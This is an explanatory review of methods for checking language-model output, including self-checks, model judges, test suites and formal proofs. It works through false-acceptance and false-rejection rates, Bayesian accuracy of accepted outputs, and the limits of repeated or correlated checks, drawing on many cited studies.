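# Checking the Output of Language Models: Self-Checks, Tests and Formal Verification

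## What is being checked and how to read a verdict

A language model is a program that generates text. People use language models to answer questions, work through mathematics and write other programs. The output tends to read well whether or not it is right, so people can check it before relying on it. They usually ask a language model to judge the output, run the output against tests, or prove in formal logic that it has some stated property. A checker is the model, test suite or formal verifier that does this, and its verdict is either to accept or to reject the output. How much an acceptance can be trusted depends on what the checker compared the output with and how often the checker errs.

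Checking starts from a requirement, which is a statement in ordinary language of what the person wants. Suppose the requirement is "return the given list of integers in sorted order", and a model answers with a Python program whose body is `return sorted(set(xs))`. The program is wrong because `set` drops repeated values, and a sorted version of a list must contain every integer as often as the original does. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], it returns [1, 2, 3] instead of [1, 2, 3, 3].

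A checker has no direct access to what the person wants, so it compares the output with a criterion that stands in for the requirement. This substitution is unavoidable, because a requirement in ordinary language may not settle what counts as right. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another, who wants only the numbers that occur once, expects [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a formal statement of the request is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, use the term "ground truth" for an ideal judge that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

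### Three criteria

When a language model checks an output, the criterion is that model's judgement. The model, called the judge, receives the requirement and the output, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict. If the same model also produced the output, the procedure is a self-check. A judge can check an output against any requirement that people can put into words, but its standard for a correct output is not fixed in advance.

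In testing, the criterion is a finite set of cases. Each case pairs an input with an expected result or a rule for recognising an acceptable one. The source of that result or rule is called the test oracle. Comparing the final number in a mathematical answer with an answer key is a test with a single case. A program that passes has behaved acceptably on the inputs in the set, but it may fail on others.

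In a proof, the criterion is a formula. For a program, that formula is a specification, usually consisting of a precondition, which defines the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. A formal verifier establishes by logical deduction that the program meets the specification. Lahiri points out that such a proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only finitely many.

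*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers used in training language models, groups unit tests with machine-checked proofs because a computer executes the response in both cases. That grouping suits a survey of training methods, but the difference in coverage between tests and proofs matters more to someone reading a verdict, which is a reason to keep them separate.

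### Sound, and still wrong

A checker is sound if it accepts only outputs that meet its own criterion. Some checkers are not sound. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, audited the checkers that come with several public benchmarks for AI agents. They removed 35 tasks from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, because the code that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, so an output could be accepted without passing the tests. Soundness is an empty notion for a model judge because its criterion is its own judgement, so its verdict always matches that criterion.

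A sound checker can still accept an output that fails the requirement, because soundness links the verdict only to the criterion, and the criterion may not match the requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sorting specification whose only condition is that the result be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably satisfies it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's benchmark includes 182 items in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in formal verifier, in which the specification and the stated requirement disagree, and the verifier reports success on all of them. A specification can also depart from a requirement in ways other than being too weak.

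The same thing happens outside formal logic. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests checkers on company accounts with deliberately inserted errors. One checker is a set of fixed rules covering 15 accounting relationships, such as that assets equal liabilities plus equity. When restricted to relationships that hold exactly in clean accounts, it raised no false alarms. It caught every error that broke a link between two financial statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors in year-over-year figures. The size of the error made almost no difference, because the checker caught any deviation from a relationship its rules covered, while errors outside those rules passed as easily at more than 20% as at less than 1%.

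Software engineers have long distinguished the two links as verification and validation. *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (Boehm, 1984) makes this distinction, and the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Boehm's wording as two questions: verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" A report by the National Academies defines verification as proving that software corresponds to its specification and validation as proving that it meets its operational goals. NASA's software engineering handbook also keeps the distinction. Running tests and proving theorems are verification. Deciding whether the tests or the formula express what the person wanted is validation, and more verification cannot settle that question. A model judge mixes the two because it reads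 the requirement and assesses the output in one step, so its verdict does not show which of them went wrong.

Critics of formal methods have made this point most forcefully about systems whose failures kill people. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked what it would have meant if someone had proved the 1960 warning system correct. He held that such a proof gives no assurance that a program will do what people intend. Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". That description is fair, but if one of the two models is the right one, a proof still establishes a good deal more than a test suite does.

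Papers use the word "sound" in different ways. Barr and colleagues call a test oracle sound if it never accepts behaviour that is wrong according to the ground truth. Lahiri means nearly the reverse, calling a specification sound if it does not reject valid programs. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a checker is sound unless they know which meaning the author intends.

### Two kinds of error

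Measured against the requirement, a checker can err in two directions. A false acceptance occurs when it accepts an output that does not meet the requirement; accepting the faulty sorting program would be one. A false rejection occurs when it rejects an output that does. Two rates describe the checker:

- α is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.
- β is the share of right outputs that it accepts, so 1 − β is the share that it wrongly rejects.

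Whether a verdict is wrong depends on what the requirement includes. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting a correct answer that rests on faulty steps is a false acceptance only if the person wanted valid reasoning and not just the number.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives examples of a wrong answer being accepted and a correct one being rejected, from a small model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ⋯ + 99 − 100, which is −50. The model wrote a different sum, followed by empty answer boxes, and a language model acting as judge accepted it. Another problem had the answer 448/15625. The model gave 0.028672, which is equal, but a rule that compared the two as text rejected it.

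The error rates from that experiment are easy to misread. The model judge made 168 false acceptances and 81 false rejections, which the paper reports as 33.6% and 16.2%, shares of all 500 answers. Calculating α requires dividing the false acceptances by the number of wrong answers instead. Since the judge rejected 81 right answers, at most 419 were wrong, so α was at least 168/419, or 0.40. Likewise, at most 332 answers were right, and the judge rejected at least 24% of those. Gupta and Joshi repeat the two percentages in their survey without the denominator.

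Papers also name errors differently. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" for a wrong response that the checker accepts. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for spotting fabricated citations, uses the same term for a false rejection, in which the tool flags a genuine citation. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on research in economic theory with language models, uses "false negative" for a false acceptance, in which the checker fails to find the flaw in a false claim. It adds that a claim that survives a checker's attacks has withstood only the attacks that were tried, so its survival is evidence but not proof.

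### From error rates to accepted outputs

Neither α nor β tells a user how far to trust an accepted output. That also depends on p, the share of outputs that were right before any checking. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs of which 600 are right (p = 0.6), and the checker has β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. It accepts 540 of the 600 right outputs and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 660 it accepts, 540 are right, or 82%. In general:

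share of accepted outputs that are right = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

The denominator is the share of all outputs that the checker accepts, here 0.66. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the formula from Bayes' rule and restates it in a form that is easier to remember. The odds that an output is right are p/(1 − p), and acceptance multiplies them by β/α. In the example, acceptance multiplies odds of 1.5 by 3, giving 4.5 to 1, or 82% again. If β equals α, the odds don't change, so acceptance gives no information about whether the output is right.

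α usually deserves more attention than β because it has more room to change the ratio. β cannot exceed 1, and most usable checkers are within a small factor of that, while α can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred. Raising β from 0.9 to 1 increases the share of accepted outputs that are right only from 82% to 83%. Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.1 increases it to 93%, and lowering α to 0.01 increases it to 99%. The following table shows this share for different values of p and α, with β fixed at 0.9.

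| Share right before checking (p) | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

On easy tasks, where p is 0.9, only about 4 of every 100 outputs accepted by the poor checker in the first column are wrong, mainly because most of the model's outputs were right before checking. On hard tasks, the same checker is close to useless by itself. At p = 0.1, three of every four outputs it accepts are wrong. Harder tasks, where the user most needs a checker, also require a better one. For 99 of every 100 accepted outputs to be right, with β at 0.9, α can be at most about 0.08 when p is 0.9, 0.014 when p is 0.6, and 0.001 when p is 0.1.

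β matters for a different reason, which is cost. Every false rejection discards a right output that someone must then produce again, and a checker can reach a very low α by rejecting nearly everything. Yin and colleagues had 19 language models write checkers for 222 agent tasks and ran these checkers on solutions already known to be right or wrong. The checkers by GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 19 on the study's main measure, accepted 67.4% of the right solutions and rejected 94.6% of the wrong ones. That puts β at 0.67 and α at no more than 0.054 (no more, because the remaining 5.4% includes crashes and time-outs as well as acceptances). Those by GPT-5.6 Terra had β of 0.57 and α of at most 0.037. If p were 0.6 on every task, about 95% of what Astra's checkers accepted would be right and about 96% for Terra's, but Terra's would throw away 43% of the right solutions against Astra's 33%. Which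 is better depends on what a fresh attempt costs.

An average can also hide checkers that reject every solution to their task, right or wrong. Such checkers produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records for nine models that Yin and colleagues examined more closely. They have an α of zero, but they also never accept a wrong solution, so a report that gave only their rate of false acceptance would make them look perfect.

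When nearly all outputs are right, even a small rate of false rejection produces more false alarms than correct rejections. *HALLMARK* calculates this effect for citations of which about 2% are fabricated. Only about 16% of the citations flagged by the best independent tool in its comparison, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be fabricated.

The formula is exact if α and β are measured on the outputs in question. In practice they come from earlier measurements, and reusing them assumes, as Aksu states explicitly, that the checker's errors are independent of the generator's, given whether the output is right or wrong. This assumption fails when the model tends to make the mistakes that the checker tends to miss, which may happen when one model does both jobs. It also fails when the mix of errors changes. In *FinVerBench*, the rule checker's false acceptance rate, α, is zero on accounts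 whose only faults are broken links between statements and 0.69 on accounts with arithmetic errors, so a single rate would not describe either group.

A better generator can cause such a change by itself. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Assume for illustration that β stays at 0.9 while the stronger generator raises p from 0.6 to 0.8. The share of accepted outputs that are right is then 81% both before and after the improvement. A user who kept using the old α after the improvement would estimate that share at 92%.

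## Asking a model to check its own answer

A self-check needs no test cases, no formula and no second model, so it is often the first check people try. It also provides the least independent evidence, because the judge has the same training as the model that wrote the answer and may repeat its mistakes. An acceptance is informative only if the check adds something the first attempt lacked, such as a calculation it skipped or a fact it did not use, and self-check procedures differ mainly in what they add.

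### The procedures and what they add

The simplest procedure is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to criticise its answer and write a better one. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, works this way. Re-reading adds little. The model can now see the complete answer, which it couldn't do while writing it, and it spends more computation on the problem. But everything that led to any error in the first answer is still in the conversation.

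A user can have a model review its output in a fresh context by opening a new session and supplying the output without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. The score was F1, which combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The fresh session's lead was statistically significant only over the second review in the original session.

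The evidence is weak. Song withdrew some broader claims from the paper's first version and excluded one run because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The fresh reviewer also worked without the original instructions, which it would need to check an answer against a requirement. A variant that included the instructions scored 23.8%. In every arrangement, the reviews missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

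Chain-of-Verification, another method from 2023, has the model derive questions from its own reasoning, answer them and then revise. This adds answers to narrower questions that the first attempt may never have considered. For the sorting program from the previous section, `return sorted(set(xs))`, a useful question would be what `set([3, 1, 3, 2])` contains. The answer is 1, 2 and 3, which shows that the program drops one of the 3s. If the model asks instead whether the result is in increasing order, the correct answer is yes and the fault stays hidden. Because the same model writes the first answer and chooses the questions, it can overlook the same thing in both steps.

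A fourth procedure works backwards from the answer to the question. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), Weng, Zhu and colleagues have the model produce several candidate answers and rewrite each one as a statement of fact. They then hide one number from the original problem, supply the candidate answer, and ask the model for the hidden number. They repeat this several times for each number and choose the candidate that most often led the model to the original values. For questions without numbers, the model judges whether the candidate and the stated conditions can all be true together.

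In one of their example problems, Dana worked 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, at $13 an hour, and the model has to work out her weekend earnings. The right answer is 13 × $13 = $169. To check it, the model solves (X + 3) × 13 = 169, where X is Saturday's hours, now hidden. It gets 10, which matches the problem. The wrong answer $286, which counts Friday as part of the weekend, gives X = 19 and fails the check. The check adds information because the first attempt didn't include this backward calculation. However, if the model counts Friday again when checking, it solves (9 + X + 3) × 13 = 286, gets 10, and finds that the wrong answer fits.

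*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the model writes its reasoning one step at a time and then judges the whole answer. If it rejects the answer, it names the first wrong step, and the system discards that step and everything after it before letting the model continue. The larger models kept an error-free beginning in about 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when they had written their reasoning as continuous text. Restarting from an error-free beginning succeeded two to four times as often as restarting from a faulty one. These figures are better for comparing the two formats than as absolute rates, because three other language models provided the reference for the first wrong step, and all three agreed only 51% of the time.

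The remaining procedure is to train the model to check its answers. This training gives it new information from outside: labels marking its earlier answers as right or wrong.

### The early dispute

Researchers disagreed at first about whether self-checks work. Weng and colleagues reported gains on all eight of their datasets. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 60.8% to 65.1%. When they added the check to a stronger method, which takes the most common of several answers, accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.3%. The older code-davinci-001 gained less than one percentage point on seven of the eight datasets.

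In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied whether models can correct their first responses without external feedback, which they called intrinsic self-correction. They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and that accuracy sometimes fell after the attempt.

The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Weng and colleagues ranked several candidate answers without asking the model to rewrite any, so a poor check could at worst select a wrong one. Huang and colleagues studied a setting in which the model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Neither study distinguishes between failures in judging the answer, explaining what is wrong with it, and acting on the explanation.

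Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, separated these jobs. They chose problems for which a short program can settle whether any proposed answer is right, so that they could swap GPT-4's judgement for a sound verifier and compare the results. There were four kinds of problem:

- Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
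- Graph colouring, in which each point of a network gets one of a fixed number of colours and no two connected points may share one.
- Blocksworld, in which a sequence of moves must rearrange blocks into a given goal state.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure with obscured names.

GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. In the self-critique condition, it proposed an answer, then judged and criticised that answer in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with the critique and all earlier attempts in the prompt, continuing until it accepted an answer or reached 15 rounds. In other conditions, the sound verifier judged the answers, and its feedback contained either the verdict alone, the first error or every error. In the last two conditions, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original prompt afresh until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts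 ran out. The table gives the percentage of instances solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no check | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, bare verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
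| Up to 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

The sound verifier improved results on all four tasks. Self-critique helped in Blocksworld but lowered the score in the other three. The drop in Game of 24, from five solved puzzles to three, could easily be chance, but the drop from 16 to 2 in graph colouring is much harder to attribute to chance.

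Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their results fit this conclusion on three of the four problems, but in Blocksworld the feedback clearly helped. Naming the first error raised the success rate there from 60% to 87%, compared with 72% for 25 fresh attempts.

They also measured GPT-4's verdicts on their own. The following table converts their counts into α and β.

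| Problem | α | β | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 7.6 |
| Graph colouring | 0.065 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| Blocksworld | 0.19 | 0.85 | 4.6 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.005 | 0.029 | 5.8 |

(The paper's accuracy of 71.8% for Blocksworld does not match its own counts, which contain 88 errors in 500 verdicts and so give 82.4%.)

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected almost every answer it checked, including 113 of the 118 right ones. Of the 30 colourings it accepted, five (17%) were right, compared with 24% of all the colourings it judged, so its acceptance was, if anything, weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. Each time it rejected a right answer, the loop continued and could end with a wrong one.

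The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because a ratio of 7.6 should help. With p at 0.05, those rates would make 29% of accepted answers right, yet the loop solved only 3% of its puzzles. This may be partly because the rates were measured on 1,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty, while the loop ran on 100 of the harder ones. The critiques may also have made later guesses worse. When GPT-4 judged expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes rejected an answer after correctly calculating that it equalled 24. In graph colouring, its critiques cited connections that did not exist.

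### Answers broken and answers repaired

Models newer than GPT-4 judge their own work somewhat better, but self-correction can still do more harm than good. Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. Averaged over rounds of checking, the models rejected 68.3% of wrong answers and kept 66.9% of right ones (α = 0.32, β = 0.67). Revision made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

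Those two percentages have different denominators, so the net effect of revision depends on the model's initial accuracy. Of 1,000 answers with p = 0.6, revision at these rates would break about 65 and repair about 25. Revising improves accuracy on average only when p is below about 0.36, so above that the user would do better to keep the first answers. This threshold is approximate because the rates are averages and will shift with difficulty, but revising is still riskier for a model that is usually right.

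Revision did most of its harm in loops that ended without the model accepting an answer. When the model used up its rounds while still rejecting its answers, 77.4% of the initially right answers ended up wrong. When it rejected an answer but could not find a wrong step, the figure was 51.3%. When it accepted an answer, revision had made only 2.5% wrong and corrected 6.4%. Samanta and colleagues therefore added a rule that restores the original answer unless the model accepts a final one. With that rule, corrections outnumbered new errors at nearly every round, and the method did better than Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification on seven of the eight models. Anyone who runs a self-correction loop can apply this rule without changing the model.

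### Errors a model misses in its own work

Whether a model catches an error may depend partly on whose answer it takes itself to be reading. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, the error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model corrected this at once when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own reply.

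Tsui summarises the gap in a figure called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0% means the model recovers from an error equally often whether the error is in its own reply or in the user's message. A value of 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own reply, although it can recover from the same error in the user's message. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Two closed models also showed the effect, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical model of why the effect arises.

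The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui planted, many of which the models could easily recognise, so it is not the share of a model's own errors that survive a self-check. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that they had the knowledge to catch. Still, the result suggests that presenting an answer as someone else's would help models catch a modest share of their real errors, and that most of the rest have some other cause.

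In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models that process both images and text answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. To test whether the models were lenient toward all errors or favored their own, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds that a model accepted its own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors.

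Using a fresh context and hiding who wrote the answer were therefore not enough. When Jin and colleagues also hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. The model was misreading the image, and rearranging the conversation doesn't change that. In a five-round loop of answering and checking, at most 5.9% of initially wrong answers ended up right, while between 66.9% and 96.0%, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted. A model may catch another model's errors more easily because it may not share the same misreading, which is the argument for using a second model.

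Results for factual questions are less discouraging. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, put about 7,200 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and had it judge each answer and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always gave its most probable answer, so random sampling does not explain the improvement. When judging, it accepted 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. With a checker like this one, a user learns much more from a rejection than from an acceptance. At those rates, a rejected answer is wrong about 84% of the time, while an accepted answer is right about 82% of the time, only a little better than the 75.5% without a check.

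The model's internal activity carried more information than its verdict. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the activations just after the end of each answer, before the model received the request to check it, and trained a simple classifier on them. Among wrong answers, the classifier was much better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which ones the model would go on to reject. It was also somewhat better than chance at predicting which revisions would be right, while stated confidence and the other outward signals were not. Given one correct revision and one incorrect one, the classifier would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using such signals requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models generally do not have.

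### When checking is easier than solving

Many problems have answers that are easier to check than to find, and much of the optimism about self-checks rests on this. Finding a valid colouring for a large network can take a very long search, while checking one only requires looking at each connection. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, because if a model answers by approximate retrieval from its training data, the complexity of the task should hardly matter. In their tests, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct colourings, even though colourings are easy to check.

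The argument holds for a self-check only if the answer can be tested without repeating the step where the first attempt went wrong, and the model carries out that test correctly. Graph colouring meets the first condition, but GPT-4 failed the second. For many medical image questions even the first is doubtful, because checking whether a shadow is in the left lung requires looking for the shadow again. On trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues compare answering to recall and checking to recognition. A person who cannot recall a name may still notice that the name they came up with is wrong, and their results suggest that a model can also use its knowledge differently once the answer is complete.

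Checking an answer by solving the problem again is a weak test when wrong answers tend to recur. If the model accepts the original answer whenever the two agree, α in the odds formula is the chance that a wrong answer recurs. At the 79% recurrence rate in the medical study, an acceptance can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.79, or about 1.27, even if right answers always recur. If the error comes from a fixed misconception, it recurs every time, so α and β are both 1 and accepting the answer leaves its odds of being right unchanged.

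The faulty sorting program can illustrate both situations. Suppose the model used `set` by oversight but would read the requirement correctly if asked about it. Tracing the program on [3, 1, 3, 2], a short calculation the model skipped in its first attempt, shows that the program drops one 3. A self-check that prompts the model to do such a trace has a good chance of catching the error if the list contains a repeated value. On [3, 1, 2], the program returns the right result, so the trace doesn't reveal the error.

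Now suppose the model takes "sorted order" to mean that each value should appear once. It traces the program correctly and gets [1, 2, 3], which matches the result it expects, so it accepts. Checking in a fresh context does not help if the model misreads the same words again. Working backwards does not help either. Sorting keeps all four integers, so no value of X lets [3, 1, X, 2] sort to [1, 2, 3]. But under the misreading, X could be 1, 2 or 3, so the check finds nothing wrong. Correcting this error requires something from outside the model, such as an expected result that the user wrote.

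Jin and colleagues designed a better self-check along the same lines. Their procedure, MirageCheck, reduces each judgement to a small observation that the answer has not already settled. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and if the two answers disagree, the procedure uses the disagreement to write a neutral question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its observation determines which one is kept. False acceptances fell by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also hid the original answer. In an earlier trial of the idea, however, the check overturned 12.1% of correct acceptances as well as 23.9% of false ones. And if the second answer repeats the original error, the procedure has no disagreement from which to write a question.

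### Training a model to check

The blind spot that Tsui measured seems to come largely from training. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the median number of words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", was zero. In two large collections generated by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples from the first of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot. Even without training, adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. But every item in that test contained an error, so the result does not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

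Correcting planted errors differs from judging real answers, and practice at solving problems does not reliably teach a model to judge them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems in two ways. In one, the model earned a reward for a correct answer. In the other, it earned a reward only for correctly judging its own answers, and each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones. A program labeled the answers by comparing them with an answer key.

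To measure checking ability, the researchers had the trained models judge solutions by another model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

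Training models to check answers also made them better at solving problems. On six mathematics benchmarks, models trained only to check were about as accurate as those trained to solve. The smallest model scored 21.7% when trained to check and 20.2% when trained to solve, while the largest scored 38.4% and 38.9%. The models trained to check also wrote much shorter solutions, about a quarter of the length for the largest model. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the largest model its best result, 40.3%.

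These gains may not carry over to other work. The labels depended on an answer key, and many tasks that people want a model to self-check don't have one. Even after training, the best of the three models misjudged about 30% of solutions. The advantage of training to check over training to solve also shrank from 16 percentage points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest, and Chen and colleagues did not test a larger model.

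## Repeating the check or using a second model

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model that accepts a wrong answer in one check may reject it in the next. A user can run the same check several times, or ask a second model, and keep an answer only if every check accepts it. This helps more when the checks miss different errors than when they miss the same ones.

### Independent checks

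One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. Aksu proves that k acceptances multiply them by (β/α)^k if the checks err independently of each other, given whether the answer is right or wrong. In the earlier example, with p = 0.6, β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, 82% of the answers accepted by one check were right. Requiring a second acceptance raises that share to 93%, a third to 98% and a fourth to over 99%.

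However, only 0.9^4, or 66%, of right answers pass all four checks, and the user needs about 2.5 attempts for each accepted answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) points out that stopping at the first rejection saves some checks without changing which answers are accepted.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses this calculation. It has one small model check each chain of reasoning three times, and gives the false acceptance rate for n independent checks as the single-check rate to the nth power. But independence is hardest to believe when the same model makes every check.

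### Errors that keep passing

Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers. If it has a 30% chance of accepting each wrong answer every time it runs, a second check removes most of the errors that passed the first. If it always accepts the same 30% and rejects the rest, a second check removes no further errors. Checking each answer once can't distinguish these cases, because α is 0.3 in both.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, covers everything between these extremes by letting α vary from one error to the next. A wrong answer with acceptance probability α passes k checks with probability α^k. Let m_k be the mean of α^k over all the generator's wrong answers. If the checker never rejects a right answer (β = 1), Bayes' rule gives:

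share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p)m_k)

When α is the same for every error, m_k equals α^k and the formula reduces to Aksu's. When α varies, m_k is larger than the kth power of the mean α from the second check on, so assuming independence gives too optimistic an answer. This happens because the errors that survive the first check are mostly ones the checker tends to accept, so the second check catches a smaller share of them.

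Han uses the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer to measure how much α varies. The correlation is 0 if α never varies and 1 if every α is either 0 or 1. The table shows Han's example, with p = 0.5, a mean α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3. The last column, calculated from the same distribution of α, gives the chance that a wrong answer passes the latest check after passing all the earlier ones.

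| Checks | Right, if independent | Right, if correlated | Chance that a surviving error passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 86% |

After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times as many as there would be if the checks were independent. After ten, it is about 3,000 times as many. Each independent check divides the odds of an error by the same number. When checks are correlated, the share of wrong answers eventually falls only as a power of the number of checks k, here about k^−1.63, so doubling k only cuts the share to about a third.

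Han's paper is a single-author theoretical note whose only tests use synthetic data. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and no one has yet shown that it is typical of real checkers. Han's model also treats the checks as interchangeable, with the same chance of accepting a given error. This assumption suits repeated runs of one language model better than a mix of different ones.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini as a checker on 1,000 competition proofs that human experts had graded. The procedure makes up to three passes over each proof, first whole, then in halves, then in quarters, and rejects it if any pass finds a flaw. Compared with one ordinary check, α fell from about 0.34 to 0.18 and β from 0.92 to 0.85, so β/α rose from 2.7 to 4.6. Three independent runs of the ordinary check would have raised the ratio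 to about 20. The comparison is rough because the later passes examine smaller pieces instead of repeating the first.

Huang and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote among repeated checks, which barely changed the results. If a checker has a 70% chance of accepting some wrong answer, adding votes makes the majority more likely to accept that answer. Rejecting an answer if even one check objects uses the minority verdicts that a majority vote discards.

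### The ceiling

Some errors may pass every time. If a model takes "sorted order" to mean that each value appears once, it can read `return sorted(set(xs))` any number of times and accept it on each. Let c be the share of wrong answers that the checker always accepts. Then:

m_k = c + (1 − c) × (mean of α^k over the other errors)

Every α in the second group is below 1, so its powers shrink towards zero as k grows, and m_k approaches c. However many checks the user runs, the share of accepted answers that are right cannot exceed

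p / (p + (1 − p)c)

All the checks together can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/c. If p is 0.5 and the checker always misses one error in ten (c = 0.1), the probability that the answer is correct can't exceed 91%. A better α on the remaining errors means the user needs fewer checks to approach that limit, but it does not raise the limit. Han cites Tsui's blind spot as evidence that such errors are common, but that figure comes from planted errors and is not an estimate of c.

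### When another check does harm

So far β has been 1. Real checkers also reject right answers, and some right answers are more likely to be rejected than others. If b_k is the mean of β^k over right answers, the formula becomes:

share of accepted answers that are right = p·b_k / (p·b_k + (1 − p)m_k)

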